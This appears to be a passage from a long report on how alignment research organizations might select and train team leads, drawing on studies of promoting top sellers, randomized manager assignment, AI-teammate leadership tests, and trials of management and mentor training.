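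The firms strongly favoured good sellers. A worker who sold twice as much as another at the same firm was about a third more likely to become a manager in the following month, and the top seller on a team was almost three times as likely as the average worker. Firms were also more likely to promote "lone wolves", who shared credit for their sales with nobody, than people who shared it with many colleagues.

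Benson and colleagues rated new managers by how much subordinates' sales changed when those subordinates moved to or from each manager. Among 1,039 new managers, those who had sold twice as much before promotion got about 6% less in sales from each subordinate. The estimate is only marginally significant. It was slightly larger for managers who took over a team they had not belonged to.

Weak sellers who were promoted must have had other strengths, so they may be quite unlike the weak sellers who weren't promoted. Benson and colleagues dealt with this by looking at borderline cases, workers who were promoted only because the firm happened to need a lot of managers that month. If firms cared only about management potential, these managers should be equally good whatever their sales had been. But those from the bottom third of sellers did best and those from the top third did worst, a difference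 unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). The firms had apparently required less management potential from their top sellers.

Luck alone cannot produce this pattern. In Lazear's model, the best performers perform less well after promotion but are still the best candidates, so high sales before promotion should predict better management, whereas among these managers they predicted worse management. A team might have had one lucky year, after which its top seller became its manager and everyone's sales fell, but that wouldn't explain why the result also held for managers who moved to a different team.

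Benson and colleagues estimated the lost sales by predicting which member of each team would have made the best manager. Those people would have got about 30% more sales from their subordinates than the managers the firms chose. Even a teammate picked at random would have done slightly better than the firms' choice. The direction of this result is more believable than the 30% figure, which is hard to take literally because it depends on extra statistical assumptions. Large sales also come in so irregularly that the estimated gaps between managers are enormous. A manager at the 75th percentile seems to more than double a worker's sales compared with the median manager.

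The firms may have known all this and promoted their top sellers anyway, because promotion is also a reward, and people who expected it may leave if someone else gets it. Teammates who had outsold a newly promoted manager were 23 percentage points less likely to be at the firm a year later than similar workers whom the new manager had outsold. The passed-over workers who stayed sold less for about three months and then recovered. Sales figures are also hard to dispute, whereas if firms promoted people for collaborating, workers could add each other's names to their deals.

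Firms seem to have considered these costs. Those with larger teams, where a bad manager does more harm, gave less weight to sales when promoting: doubling the average team size weakened the link between sales and promotion by almost 30%. The link was also weaker at firms where commission made up more of workers' income, presumably because workers already had a financial reason to sell. Benson and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that the firms were making a mistake. The 30% cost can be read as the minimum the incentive would have to be worth for the policy to make sense.

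An alignment organization probably needs this incentive less, because its researchers already get credit through papers and reputation, and many took the job because they worry about alignment. But the departures could hurt it more, because a team of eight would be in serious trouble if it passed over its best researcher and then lost them.

The negative link between doing the job well and managing others well may not carry over to research. A salesperson can do very well by guarding clients and ignoring colleagues, which is harder in a field where most papers have several authors. The finding that people who had shared credit with more colleagues tended to make better managers seems more relevant. The evidence is only suggestive, since the difference was no longer statistically significant when Benson and colleagues compared only borderline cases. Still, an alignment team can easily ask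 whom its junior researchers go to when they get stuck.

### Assigning managers at random

Company records show how well people manage only if the company chose to promote them. Weidmann and colleagues avoided this problem by appointing the managers themselves. They brought 555 people, mostly students in their twenties, to a laboratory at the University of Essex and made 186 of them managers. Each manager led up to four different pairs of workers, for about 15 minutes each. The teams solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and a team's overall score was the lowest of its three scores. The manager decided who worked on what and was the only one who could see the overall score, but had to ask the workers which type of problem was limiting it.

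Everyone had taken problem-solving tests beforehand, so the experiment could separate managing skill from problem-solving skill. With the team's problem-solving ability held constant, a manager one standard deviation better than average raised the team's score by 0.22 standard deviations. Better managers kept track of which problems needed attention, gave people tasks that suited them and kept them motivated. Allocating tasks well mattered less than the other two.

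Before the teamwork began, everyone rated how much they wanted to be a manager on a scale from 1 to 10. In half of the sessions the keenest people got the job, and in the other half a lottery decided. Teams with keen managers scored 0.13 standard deviations lower. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and it shrank to about 0.10 when Weidmann and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the teams. This is fairly weak evidence that keen people manage worse, but much stronger evidence that they don't manage better, because the 95% confidence interval extends only to an advantage of about 0.02 standard deviations.

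Overconfidence may be the reason. People who strongly wanted to manage overrated their own performance more than others did. Among them, those who rated their people skills highest did worst on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and the more extraverted ones tended to manage worse.

Two tests predicted good management among the people who got the job by lottery, though both correlations were modest, at a little over 0.2. One was a standard test of reasoning with unfamiliar patterns. The other, the Assignment Game, measures how well someone allocates limited resources when they have a lot to keep track of. Age, gender, work experience and personality predicted very little.

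Weidmann and colleagues then simulated the Peter principle by looking at how well the lottery managers who were best at solving problems alone had managed. Choosing managers by the Assignment Game gave significantly better managers than this, and managers 0.7 standard deviations better than letting the keenest people take charge. The simulation probably overstates the Assignment Game's advantage, because it covered only 90 lottery managers and reused the data that had shown the test worked. It also leaves out the main drawback of promoting a researcher, which is that an alignment lead gives up part of their research, because the managers in the laboratory carried on solving problems alongside their workers.

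The results outside the laboratory are encouraging but mixed. Among 94 store managers at a South American retailer, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the Assignment Game were about 0.2 standard deviations better at raising sales, but the reasoning test had no predictive value. Weidmann and colleagues also found LinkedIn records for 73 people who had been managers in the experiment. Those who had managed one standard deviation better had received 0.16 more promotions a year in their real careers, against an average of 0.25. Promotions are a questionable measure of managerial skill here, because the Peter principle is about employers promoting the wrong people.

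Fifteen minutes of puzzles is very different from a year of alignment research, and nobody in the experiment had to hire, give difficult feedback or decide whether a research direction was worth pursuing. But the result about keenness is easy to act on. An organization that picks only among volunteers may miss good candidates, and it can also approach people who would never have put themselves forward. Neel Nanda, for example, had not planned to lead a team at Google DeepMind.

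### Testing leaders with AI teammates

Watching each candidate lead several randomly chosen teams is slow and expensive, according to *Leadership Skills*, a summary from NBER, an American economics research organization. AI teammates might make it cheap. Weidmann, Xu and Deming tried this in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, an experiment published in April 2025. The 249 participants, a figure from the think tank AEI's blog post *Measuring and Building Human Leadership in an AI World* (2025), led teams of people and teams of AI agents through puzzles. Each teammate held different information, which the leader had to draw out to find the answer.

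The leaders' scores with AI agents correlated at 0.81 with their effect on human teams, which is unusually high for a test of a social skill. Good leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions and had more back-and-forth in conversation. If the correlation were the same in real jobs, an organization that promoted the top scorer among its 20 researchers would get a lead about 1.5 standard deviations above average at management, compared with 0.56 if it promoted the best researcher, as in the earlier example.

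People who are good at getting information out of AI teammates in a short puzzle are apparently good at getting it out of human ones, but that link almost certainly wouldn't hold for leading a research team, which also involves careers, conflicts and months of uncertainty. The experiment doesn't show that practice with agents makes anyone better with people. It is also weak evidence about skill with the coding agents that researchers now direct every day, which need clear goals and careful checking more than they need someone to draw information out of them. An organization could reasonably use such a test to notice promising people it would otherwise have overlooked, but not to turn anyone down.

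### The case for expert leaders

Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership at Bayes Business School in London, has argued that experts should lead organizations full of experts. She found that British research universities tended to improve more in later national assessments if their heads had been highly cited scholars. She and colleagues found that American economics departments tended to do better research after appointing a highly cited chair, and that basketball teams won more games under coaches who had been outstanding players. In a separate study, she and colleagues found that employees were more satisfied with their jobs when their boss could have done the work competently.

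Expertise could plausibly help for several reasons. An expert can recognize good work before others do, knows what conditions specialists need, and can set a high standard without seeming hypocritical. Good researchers may also be more willing to join a team if they respect the person running it.

None of these studies assigned leaders at random. A department that is already improving may find it easier to attract a famous chair, and a famous chair brings in other well-known researchers. Goodall and her colleagues measured results after the leader arrived, which helps but doesn't rule out these explanations.

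The findings only partly conflict with the sales study. The managers Benson and colleagues studied had all worked in sales, so the data cannot show whether outsiders would have done better or worse. Goodall also says that leaders need management skills and experience as well as expertise. But her results on cited scholars and star players suggest that more expertise is better even among experts, whereas in sales it was worse.

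The difference may come from who judges the work. Customers decide whether a salesperson has done well, so the manager only has to read the sales figures. In research, often only another expert can tell a hopeless project from a slow one. An alignment lead who can't do this may keep hopeless projects going, which could do far more harm than clumsy feedback. If researchers' records have a correlation of 0.6 with their ability to choose projects, the researcher with the best record out of 20 would be 1.12 standard deviations above average at choosing projects, but only 0.56 above average at managing people.

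How much research skill should count in choosing a manager then depends on who else can supply research judgement. At the AI Security Institute, where the chief scientist directs the alignment team's research, the manager can be a less distinguished researcher. In a new nonprofit whose lead has to create the research agenda, appointing someone with average research judgement would be reckless.

Most organizations can promote someone who is good at both research and management. Suppose the organization with 20 researchers picks the best manager among its top five researchers. If the correlation between research and management skill is still 0.3, this person will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean at management and 1.3 at research, compared with 0.56 and 1.87 for the best researcher. In practice nobody can identify the best manager with certainty, but even a measure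 that has a correlation of 0.5 with management skill would find someone about 0.9 standard deviations above average at management. The gain in management skill is large and the loss in research skill is small because the top few researchers are similar at research but vary widely as managers.

### Separate career ladders

The incentive problem in sales exists because promotion to management is such a large part of the reward. Many technology companies and research laboratories therefore have separate career ladders for managers and experts. A researcher can rise from junior to senior to principal scientist without managing anyone, and each grade matches a management grade in pay and standing. The organization can then reward its best researcher without making them a manager, and choose leads for their ability to lead.

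This only works if the ladders are equal in practice. A common complaint is that companies use the expert ladder to console people who failed as managers, or that experts get the title and the money while managers still make the decisions. Equal pay may not be enough either. Commission already rewards good salespeople generously, yet Benson and colleagues found that firms still promoted their top sellers. Status probably matters to salespeople, and influence over what gets researched probably matters more to alignment researchers. If the only way to influence the agenda is to become a lead, ambitious researchers will want to become leads whether or not they would enjoy the work or be good at it.

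Anthropic pairs a technical lead with a team manager on its interpretability teams, so the technical lead keeps a say over the science. A nonprofit with ten staff is too small for separate career ladders for researchers and managers, but it can still pay its best researcher as much as its lead and consult that researcher before changing direction. It can also agree in advance that a lead may return to research without a pay cut.

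### Trial periods

An organization can also let a researcher try the job before either side commits. The researcher might lead one project with two colleagues for six months, agreeing in advance to return to their own research afterward unless everyone wants to continue. If this takes half of the researcher's time, the trial uses a quarter of a researcher-year. A period as a research manager may offer a similar test of fit.

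The agreed end date is important because organizations rarely reverse promotions, and ending a trial on schedule isn't a demotion. Lazear takes the rarity of demotions as a sign that most promotions were right. That may be true, but demoting someone is also embarrassing for everyone involved, and an organization may keep a mediocre lead for years to avoid it.

A trial as lead gives evidence about leading rather than research, but the results of one project are a poor guide to how well someone led it. In the Essex experiment, a manager one standard deviation better than average raised the team's score by 0.28 standard deviations overall, so a single team's score has a correlation of only about 0.28 with the quality of its manager. That is no better than the 0.3 assumed for research skill. Averaging the scores of four teams with the same manager raises the correlation to about 0.5. A lead has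 more chance to make a difference in a research project than in a 15-minute puzzle, because the project is longer, but its result also depends heavily on whether the idea happened to be right.

It is therefore better to judge a trial by what the lead did, such as whether they noticed within days that someone was stuck, whether a junior colleague's plan improved after they discussed it, and whether they stopped an experiment that was going nowhere or let it run because stopping it would have been awkward. The two colleagues will know most of this, and somebody other than the candidate should ask them in private. People try harder while a promotion is at stake, so it is worth asking again six months after the appointment. Someone should also ask the candidate whether they want to lead, because they may have found that they would rather run experiments.

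## Management courses and what experiments find about them

A new team lead has probably had no training in management, and the usual remedy is a course. Studies of these courses report large gains on average, but most of the studies can't separate the effect of the course from everything else that happened to the manager that year. A few randomized trials did isolate the course's effect, and they suggest that courses help, though by less than those averages imply, and that the benefit depends a lot on who attends.

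### What a first course covers

Most first courses for managers cover one-to-one meetings, delegation, goals, feedback and difficult conversations. In a one-to-one, the lead meets each person privately, often every week, to discuss whatever is blocking them. Delegating means agreeing on the result, the deadline, which decisions the other person can make alone, and when the two will next check progress. Goals have to be specific enough that both people will later agree on whether the team met them, such as "decide by the end of March whether this detection method works on two more models" rather than "understand deception in models better". For difficult conversations, such as telling someone that their work isn't good enough, trainers usually advise raising the problem early and then listening.

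Most people could learn all this from a short book, so a good course spends most of its time on practice. To teach feedback, for example, a trainer might start by telling leads to describe what the person did, explain what it led to, ask how the person sees it, and agree on what happens next. The trainer then acts out a bad and a good version of the same conversation. In the bad version, the lead tells a researcher to be "more rigorous", and the researcher has no idea what to change. In the good version, the lead points out that the researcher spent three weeks on a complicated method before checking whether a simple one worked just as well, and asks what got in the way.

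Participants then try the conversation in threes, with one playing the lead, one playing the researcher and one watching. The observer might point out that the lead talked for four minutes before asking a question, and the lead tries again. Before the next session, everyone has to hold one such conversation with someone on their own team. The group starts that session by discussing the conversations that went badly, which is often the most useful part.

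### The average of 335 samples

*Leadership Training Design, Delivery, and Implementation* (Lacerenza, Reyes and colleagues, 2017) pooled 335 samples of employees who had taken leadership, management or supervisory training. It found sizeable improvements in outcomes at all four of Kirkpatrick's levels.

| Level | Effect size | Percentile that someone at the median would reach |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 0.63 | 74th |
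| Learning | 0.73 | 77th |
| Behaviour at work | 0.82 | 79th |
| Results | 0.72 | 76th |

People changed their behaviour more than they learned, which is a little odd. The most likely explanation is that the figures for each level come from different sets of studies with different measures, so they don't follow one group of managers from the classroom to the team's results.

QIC-WD's *Leadership Training* (2021), a summary of the same research for American child welfare agencies, gives the gains as percentages: 28% for leadership behaviours on the job, 25% for organizational outcomes and only 8% for outcomes among subordinates. These look like shifts in percentile rank rather than percentage increases in output, so 28% would mean a move from the 50th percentile to the 78th.

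The courses that did best combined explanation, demonstration and practice. If a trainer can use only one of these, QIC-WD recommends practice. Other features mattered at some levels and not at others:

| Feature of the course | Learning | Behaviour at work | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers first analyzed what participants needed | Larger gain | Larger gain | No difference |
| Participants received feedback | No difference | Larger gain | No difference |
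| Sessions spread over time | No difference | Larger gain | Larger gain |
| Teaching face to face instead of virtually | No difference | Larger gain | Unknown |
| Longer course | No difference | No difference | Larger gain |
| Voluntary attendance | No difference | Larger gain | Smaller gain |

The evidence is most convincing for spacing out the sessions. People can learn the material just as well in one long weekend, but spaced sessions let them try it at work in between. Self-taught courses did much worse than courses with an instructor. Junior leaders changed their behaviour more than middle and senior ones did, which is encouraging for someone who has just taken over a team.

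These are comparisons between courses, though, and the features were not randomly assigned. An employer who pays for a careful analysis of needs probably also hires a better trainer. Lacerenza and colleagues also examined 15 features at up to four levels, which allows as many as 60 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, about three of those would look important by chance alone. The advice to practise, get feedback and spread out the sessions is still sensible, and takes little effort to follow.

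One of the pooled studies, by Latham and Saari in 1979, tested a course much like the feedback example. The course gave participants 18 hours of explanation, demonstration, practice and feedback over several sessions, according to the supplement to the meta-analysis. The 20 people who took it scored 1.18 standard deviations higher on behaviour at work than 20 who didn't. With so few people, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.9, but even 0.5 would be a worthwhile gain from 18 hours of training.

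### How weak studies inflate the average

Most of the other studies are less informative. In roughly six out of ten of the 335 samples, researchers only compared the same people before and after the course. Suppose that new leads get an average rating of 62 out of 100 from their teams when they start and 70 a year later, and that the standard deviation is 10. A before-and-after study would report an effect size of 0.8. But new leads improve with practice anyway. If others who took no course went from 62 to 67 in the same year, the course added only three points:

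(70 − 62) / 10 = 0.8, before and after only

[(70 − 62) − (67 − 62)] / 10 = 0.3, compared with untrained leads

This problem is especially bad for first-time managers, because they learn so much in their first year on the job.

*In pursuit of causality in leadership training research* (Martin, Hughes and colleagues) lists several other ways these studies can go wrong. Companies often send "rising talent" on courses, and those people would have done well anyway. Weak managers may leave before the second survey, which raises the average of those who remain. Filling in the first questionnaire can make team members notice things about their boss that they hadn't considered before. And people who know that their boss has been on a course may report an improvement because they expect one.

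Even a study with a proper control group can't fully show why a course worked if the control group gets nothing. A course also gives managers a break from work, some attention and a chance to meet colleagues with the same problems, and any of these might help. Martin and colleagues prefer to compare leadership training with a different kind of training. They found that most studies didn't meet even the basic requirements for showing cause and effect, and they criticize Lacerenza and others for pooling studies with such different designs.

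Some of the results are hard to believe. The supplement lists an effect size of 11.3 from a study of nine people and one of 8.1 from a study of 328. For comparison, the difference in average height between men and women is about two standard deviations. Giving larger studies more weight limits the influence of the nine-person study, but not of the 328-person study.

The true effect is probably smaller than 0.7 or 0.8, though not necessarily zero, and some courses have no effect on some outcomes. *Leadership and Job Satisfaction* reports a year-long randomized experiment with leaders and employees from hundreds of Danish organizations, in which the training had no direct effect on changes in employees' job satisfaction.

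### Training supervisors in Indian garment factories

The best evidence on results comes from the factories of Shahi Exports, India's largest contract manufacturer of ready-made clothes. In *On the Allocation and Impacts of Managerial Training*, Adhvaryu, Murathanoglu and Nyshadham (2023) randomly offered about half of 1,849 supervisors a course of 25 weekly one-hour sessions. The course covered communication, planning, problem-solving, motivating workers and handling stress. In some sessions, supervisors role-played giving and asking for constructive feedback. In another, groups planned how their teams would fill a made-up order.

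The trained supervisors learned the material. Their test scores more than doubled in the last two of the four modules, while untrained supervisors who took the same tests hardly improved.

Their teams also produced more. The firm measures a production line's efficiency as garments made divided by the target, and the average line reached about 56%. During training, lines on which every supervisor took the course were 4.1 percentage points more efficient than lines on which none did, a relative gain of 7.3%. In the six months after the course ended, the gain was 5.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 11%. Lazear's service company would have got a similar improvement by replacing an average boss with one who was a standard deviation better.

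Before the course, the standard deviation in efficiency across lines was about 9.3 percentage points. The effect was therefore roughly 0.44 standard deviations during training and 0.35 afterward, around half of the 0.72 that Lacerenza and colleagues report for results.

Before the draw, the researchers asked the middle managers above the supervisors to rank the supervisors by how much they would benefit from the course. Lines whose supervisors the managers had ranked low gained about 12% after the course, while those with highly ranked supervisors gained essentially nothing. If the firm had run a small pilot with the recommended supervisors, as firms usually do, it would have concluded that the course was useless.

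The middle managers had also rated each supervisor's skill at managing people and organizing production, and Adhvaryu and colleagues estimate that the firm could have used those ratings to pick people who would gain a lot. But the middle managers seem to have been trying to keep supervisors from leaving. When a supervisor quits, a middle manager often has to fill in and then train the replacement. In a later survey of 50 managers, all said they would offer perks such as training to keep a talented supervisor.

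Trained supervisors were 15% less likely to quit. The reduction was 22% among those ranked high and 3% among those ranked low, which fits the explanation, but the study was too small to show that the two groups really differed. The researchers calculated that the extra output was worth many times more to the firm than the lower turnover.

An alignment organization could make the same mistake by sending its most promising lead on a course to show appreciation, when a lead who avoids difficult conversations needs it more. But research leads take far longer to replace than the factory's line supervisors, so a course that persuades a good lead to stay might be worth the money even if it teaches them nothing.

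There are good reasons not to expect 6% more research from such a course. The factory supervisors had been in the job for about five years on average, and only 12% had finished high school. Their work involves moving people between machines and spotting bottlenecks hour by hour. Two of the researchers also help to run a nonprofit that works on this topic, and the team designed the course it tested. But the course takes only 25 hours, or about three working days. By the earlier break-even calculation, if a lead manages eight people, raising their output by less than 0.2% would make up for the lost time. If the effect in research were a tenth of the effect in the factories, it would still be more than three times the break-even figure.

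### Training leaders together with their teams

The trial closest to office work took place in Turkey. Alan, Corekcioglu and Sutter (2021), in *Improving Workplace Climate in Large Corporations*, recruited 20 large companies in sectors such as energy, defence and finance, and randomly chose 10 to get a training programme first. The study covered more than 3,000 professionals at the companies' headquarters, about 17% of whom led other people.

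This unusual programme began with five online workshops of about two hours each, in which leaders and subordinates swapped roles, said what they expected of each other and practised respectful language. Groups then had eight weeks to design a project to improve relations in their department, with regular comments from the trainers, and presented it to the company's top executives. One group proposed that colleagues swap desks for a few hours and try each other's jobs.

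In the ten companies offered training, about 40% of the study's participants attended, and three-quarters of the attendees were not official leaders. Alan and colleagues compared everyone in these companies with everyone in the others, whether or not they had attended, so the results don't depend on who chose to go. Subordinates in the trained companies rated their leaders 0.21 standard deviations higher on professionalism and 0.22 higher on empathy, and were 8 percentage points more likely to name their leader as their main source of professional help. Workplace satisfaction rose by 0.27 standard deviations overall, but leaders noticed no improvement in the workplace. Leaders were 4 percentage points less likely to quit during the eight-month programme.

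Most of this evidence comes from surveys of people who knew about the training, taken soon after the workshops, and the trial didn't measure how much anyone produced. Two results are harder to explain as polite survey answers. The drop in resignations comes from company records. The other result comes from a game in which employees competed with an anonymous colleague for real money and could pay to destroy some of the colleague's work. People in the trained companies spent 12% less on sabotage. Still, the researchers randomized only 20 companies, during a pandemic and a national ban on dismissals.

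The trial also can't show what would have happened if only the leaders had gone. Subordinates who have just spent ten hours talking about good leadership may be more willing to ask their boss for help. A small alignment team could easily train together, which is a reason to try it.

*Effects of Supportive Leadership Behaviors on Employee Satisfaction, Engagement, and Performance* (Haeckl and Rege, 2025) tested a much shorter intervention. Some leaders in a large corporation got a brief training in encouraging people and valuing their effort. Each then led a meeting of three or four people who, according to the trial's registration, came from different companies within the group and so mostly didn't know each other. The training raised satisfaction with the meeting by 0.28 standard deviations and engagement by 0.18. So leaders can apply simple advice at once, at least with strangers and for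 the length of one meeting. The experiment did not test whether they keep applying it under the stress of everyday work.

The evidence on technical professions is weaker. Doctors resemble researchers in some ways, since they train for years in a specialty and then have to manage other specialists. *Evidence-based medical leadership development*, a systematic review, found 117 studies of leadership programmes for doctors but classed only 28 as more reliable. The median study scored 8.5 out of 18 on a standard scale of research quality.

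There is better evidence that management training helps whole companies. The American government ran a large training programme for war suppliers between 1940 and 1945, and instructors reached only some firms, more or less by chance. *Not All Management Training Is Created Equal* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2019) used data on all 11,575 firms that applied and found that the training improved firms' performance. *The Effectiveness of Management Training Programs* (2023), a meta-analysis of 68 programmes, also found gains on average in productivity, profits and survival. Many of these gains may come from better business practices, such as bookkeeping and stock control, which an alignment lead rarely needs.

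### Conditions for using the training at work

Courses can also fail when the right people attend but don't get to practise what they learn. A researcher who learns to delegate in March but has nobody to delegate to until September will have forgotten most of it. It is better to wait until the lead has a team and then choose weekly sessions over a single block. Some skills come up too rarely to practise on the job. A lead with three people might have one really difficult conversation a year, so role-play may be the only rehearsal they get. Regular discussions of anonymous cases, like those that the MATS research managers held in London, would give them more practice.

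A lead's boss can unintentionally undo the training. For example, a lead may return from a course determined to let a junior researcher design the next experiment. If the director then asks the lead detailed questions about it in front of the whole group, the lead will probably take the design back. In the Turkish trial, leaders in the trained companies were 28% less likely than other leaders to name their boss as a source of professional support, and turned to peers and subordinates instead. This difference came from leaders whose bosses had not taken part in the study.

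That finding has at least two possible explanations. The leaders may have learned what good support looks like and realized that they weren't getting it, or they may simply have made friends in the workshops. Neither would mean that they used their new skills less. Still, it would take a research director little time to sit in on a session, ask the lead which one or two habits they want to change, and check a month later how it is going.

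### How long the gains last

The garment trial tracked production for the longest time. The monthly gains grew for about four months, peaked, and then shrank, but they stayed above zero until the data ended 20 months after the course began. For many lines, that was almost a year after the last session. The skills may have lasted better than the shrinking gains suggest, because the researchers kept measuring each supervisor's original line even if the supervisor had left or moved, and untrained supervisors may have copied what worked.

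The peak also came before most supervisors were halfway through the course, which took nine months on average. A shorter version might have done nearly as well, although the meta-analysis links longer courses to better results. In Turkey, the researchers surveyed people only once after the workshops, and Haeckl and Rege's results cover a single meeting.

None of these trials measured how long new leads took to become competent, which is what an organization short of leads most wants to know. A course might help people become good leads sooner or make them better leads in the long run, and a comparison at one date can't show which happened. If trained leads are ahead after six months but no better than untrained leads after eighteen, the course helped them improve sooner but didn't make them better in the long run.

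Adhvaryu and colleagues asked their 50 managers how long a new supervisor takes to learn the necessary skills, and 72% said one week, 24% said two or three weeks, and 4% said a month or more. These are opinions about the basics of a factory job, where feedback comes far faster than in research.

To measure time to competence, an organization would have to decide in advance what counts as competent. It might ask each lead's team the same few questions every two months, such as whether they know their priorities and get useful feedback, and record when the lead's scores first match the average for experienced leads. If several organizations did this in a randomized trial, the repeated measurements could provide at least some evidence of whether trained leads reached that average months earlier than untrained ones.

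## Leadership training for heads of scientific laboratories

Heads of university laboratories have more in common with alignment leads than garment supervisors do. They usually get the job because of their research, then have to recruit and manage people, often without any training. In *The need for sustainable leadership in academia*, Haage, Voss and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 233 British professors in which 60% said that research and scholarship had been the only basis for their appointment. Research funders have offered new laboratory heads management courses since at least 2002. In a fairly large randomized trial of training for scientists who supervise others, the trained scientists thought they had improved, and the people they supervised thought so too, but much less clearly.

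### How laboratory heads and junior researchers see management

In 2018 the journal Nature surveyed 3,200 scientists about working life in their laboratories. Monya Baker, a senior editor there, told CAI, an American public radio station, that laboratory heads had a much more positive view than their graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a PhD). Two-thirds of the heads had received no training in running a laboratory or managing staff. Among those who had, five found it useful for every one who did not.

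Baker also said that laboratory heads weren't checking raw data often enough, and that junior researchers welcomed it when they did. This should reassure an alignment lead who hesitates to open someone's logs for fear of seeming distrustful. Leads have more reason to look now that AI agents write so much of the code.

Later surveys suggest that managers' confidence is a poor guide to how well they manage. The British research charity Wellcome surveyed more than 4,000 researchers for *What researchers think about the culture they work in*. Of those who managed people, 80% said they had the knowledge and skills to manage a diverse team, but only 48% had received training, so at least 32% were confident without any. Only 55% of the researchers who had a manager had received feedback on their performance in the past year, and 49% had had a formal appraisal. Wellcome did not match managers with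 their own staff, so the confident managers may not be the ones who gave no feedback. Still, it would be odd for nearly half of researchers to go a year without feedback if four in five managers were as good as they believed.

Haage and colleagues found much less confidence in Germany. Of the academics who said they held a leading position, 73% did not feel well prepared for it, though the article elsewhere gives the figure as 64%. Most of these people did not run a laboratory. Of the 368 respondents, 59% called themselves leaders, but only 16% were group leaders or professors. Haage and colleagues think leadership begins when a PhD student first supervises someone. The German and Wellcome results could both be right if people feel unprepared at first and gain confidence with time, whether or not their leadership improves.

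The largest recent survey is Vitae's *Strengthening the UK Higher Education Research Workforce* (2025), with 13,334 responses from staff and research students at 53 British institutions. Almost all managers felt able to recruit fairly (94%) and support people's career hopes (93%), but fewer felt able to respond to bullying and harassment (76%) or advise someone on moving to another post in the institution (47%). Managers seem least confident in conversations that are rare and go badly. Among staff who only do research, 57% wanted leadership training and 29% had completed some.

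Poor supervision may also drive people out of research. *With great power comes great responsibility* analyzed responses from 2,604 current and former researchers in 65 countries. Of those who had left, 48% gave bad experiences with supervisors as a reason, about as many as cited job insecurity or money. They complained most about poor communication, disregard for their wellbeing, micromanagement and competitiveness. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true share is probably lower. But the result fits Hoffman and Tadelis's finding that employees of better people managers were less likely to quit.

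### What the courses teach

The Burroughs Wellcome Fund and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, two American funders of biomedical research, ran courses for new laboratory heads in 2002 and 2005 and turned them into a free book, *Making the Right Moves* (2006). The second edition added chapters on laboratory leadership, project management and teaching. Other chapters cover hiring, mentoring, time management and record keeping. An alignment lead could skip the advice on negotiating a faculty post and getting tenure, but most of the rest applies to any research group.

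EMBO, a European organization for life scientists, has run leadership courses since 2005. The programme for EMBO's *Laboratory Leadership for Group Leaders (and equivalent)* lists about 25 hours of sessions over four consecutive days. The garment supervisors in India had the same amount of teaching spread over 25 weeks. The main topics are:

| Topic | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Coaching the people in the laboratory | 3 hours |
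| Personality types | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| Communication and challenging conversations | 2 hours |
| Handling conflict | 2 hours |
| The different roles a leader plays | 2 hours |
| Delegating, and helping people solve their own problems | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| What staff, laboratory heads and directors expect of one another | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Preparing and running job interviews | 1 hour 30 minutes |
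| Giving feedback | 1 hour |

Much of this would suit an alignment lead. Participants bring a real conflict from their own laboratory and work through it in the group. In the delegation session, they learn to adapt how they hand over a task to the person receiving it. In the interview session, they learn a structured method for comparing candidates on the same information.

The time spent on personality types is harder to justify. The course gives them about as much time as delegation and feedback combined, and it teaches the Enneagram, a system of nine types with little scientific support. Discussing types may still help laboratory heads notice that other people think differently. No session covers choosing research projects, probably because EMBO assumes that people who have been chosen to run a laboratory can already do this. That assumption is riskier for someone who takes over an alignment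 team after a few months in the field.

EMBO's course also suits people who work mainly at a computer. Goscé describes a three-day version held in London in February 2024 for women who model infectious diseases. Their work is closer to alignment research than laboratory biology is. A four-day course in the United States in July 2024 cost $3,000 for members of the American Society for Cell Biology (ASCB) and $3,200 for non-members. Time may be a bigger obstacle than price, since two-thirds of respondents to Vitae's survey had spent four days or less on training of any kind in the past year.

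Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a research institute near New York, has offered another four-day workshop, which gave more time to feedback. The schedule for its *Leadership in Bioscience* (2016) set aside three and a half hours for setting goals, giving feedback and evaluating performance. In *Van Andel Research Institute*, Carl Cohen, who ran the workshop, lists negotiation, running scientific meetings and presenting oneself among its most popular topics. He also taught the workshop's main modules at the Van Andel institute in Michigan as eight sessions over two months.

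Participants like these courses. Limonta (2014), in *From a Science Management Workshop Participant*, calls the days at Cold Spring Harbor wonderful, and Cohen describes the feedback from Michigan as positive and heartening. The Cancer Researcher's *Stimulating and inspiring* (2026) quotes someone who called an EMBO workshop one of the best professional experiences of their life. These comments reflect reaction, the first of Kirkpatrick's four levels, and show little about whether laboratories run better afterwards.

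### The randomized trial of mentor training

Pfund et al. (2014) tested a shorter and narrower course at 16 medical research centres in the United States and Puerto Rico. They enrolled 283 faculty mentors, each with one person whose research they supervised. These mentees ranged from PhD students to junior faculty. Of the mentors, 144 were randomly assigned to the course and 139 were not.

The course took eight hours, usually in four sessions of two hours, spread over five weeks on average. Groups of mentors discussed cases, compared how they had handled similar problems and wrote plans for changing their own practice. They worked on six skills:

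- communicating well
- agreeing on what mentor and mentee expect of each other
- judging how well the mentee understands the research
- working with people from different backgrounds
- helping the mentee become independent
- supporting the mentee's career

Before the course and three months after it, mentors and their mentees both rated the mentor's skill on 26 items, from 1 (not at all skilled) to 7 (extremely skilled). The researchers did not tell mentees whether their mentor had taken the course, and 93% still didn't know at the end. This mostly kept mentees' expectations of the course out of their ratings.

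The second questionnaire also asked everyone to rate the mentor's original skill in hindsight. Suppose a mentor gives herself a 5 for agreeing on expectations before the course. During the course, she realizes she has never asked her students what they want from her. Afterwards, she decides she used to be a 4 and is now a 5. Comparing her ratings from before and after the course shows no change, but comparing her hindsight rating with her current one shows a gain of one point.

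| Measure | Trained mentors | Untrained mentors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors' ratings of themselves, before and after | +0.40 | +0.18 | below 0.001 |
| Mentors' ratings of themselves, looking back | +0.70 | +0.20 | below 0.001 |
| Mentees' ratings of the mentor, before and after | No significant difference | No significant difference | 0.20 |
| Mentees' ratings of the mentor, looking back | +0.35 | +0.16 | 0.003 |
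| Mentors who said they had changed something they do | 87% | 42% | below 0.001 |
| Mentees who noticed at least one improvement | 68% | 57% | 0.053 |
| Mentees who noticed two or more improvements | 44% | 24% | 0.002 |

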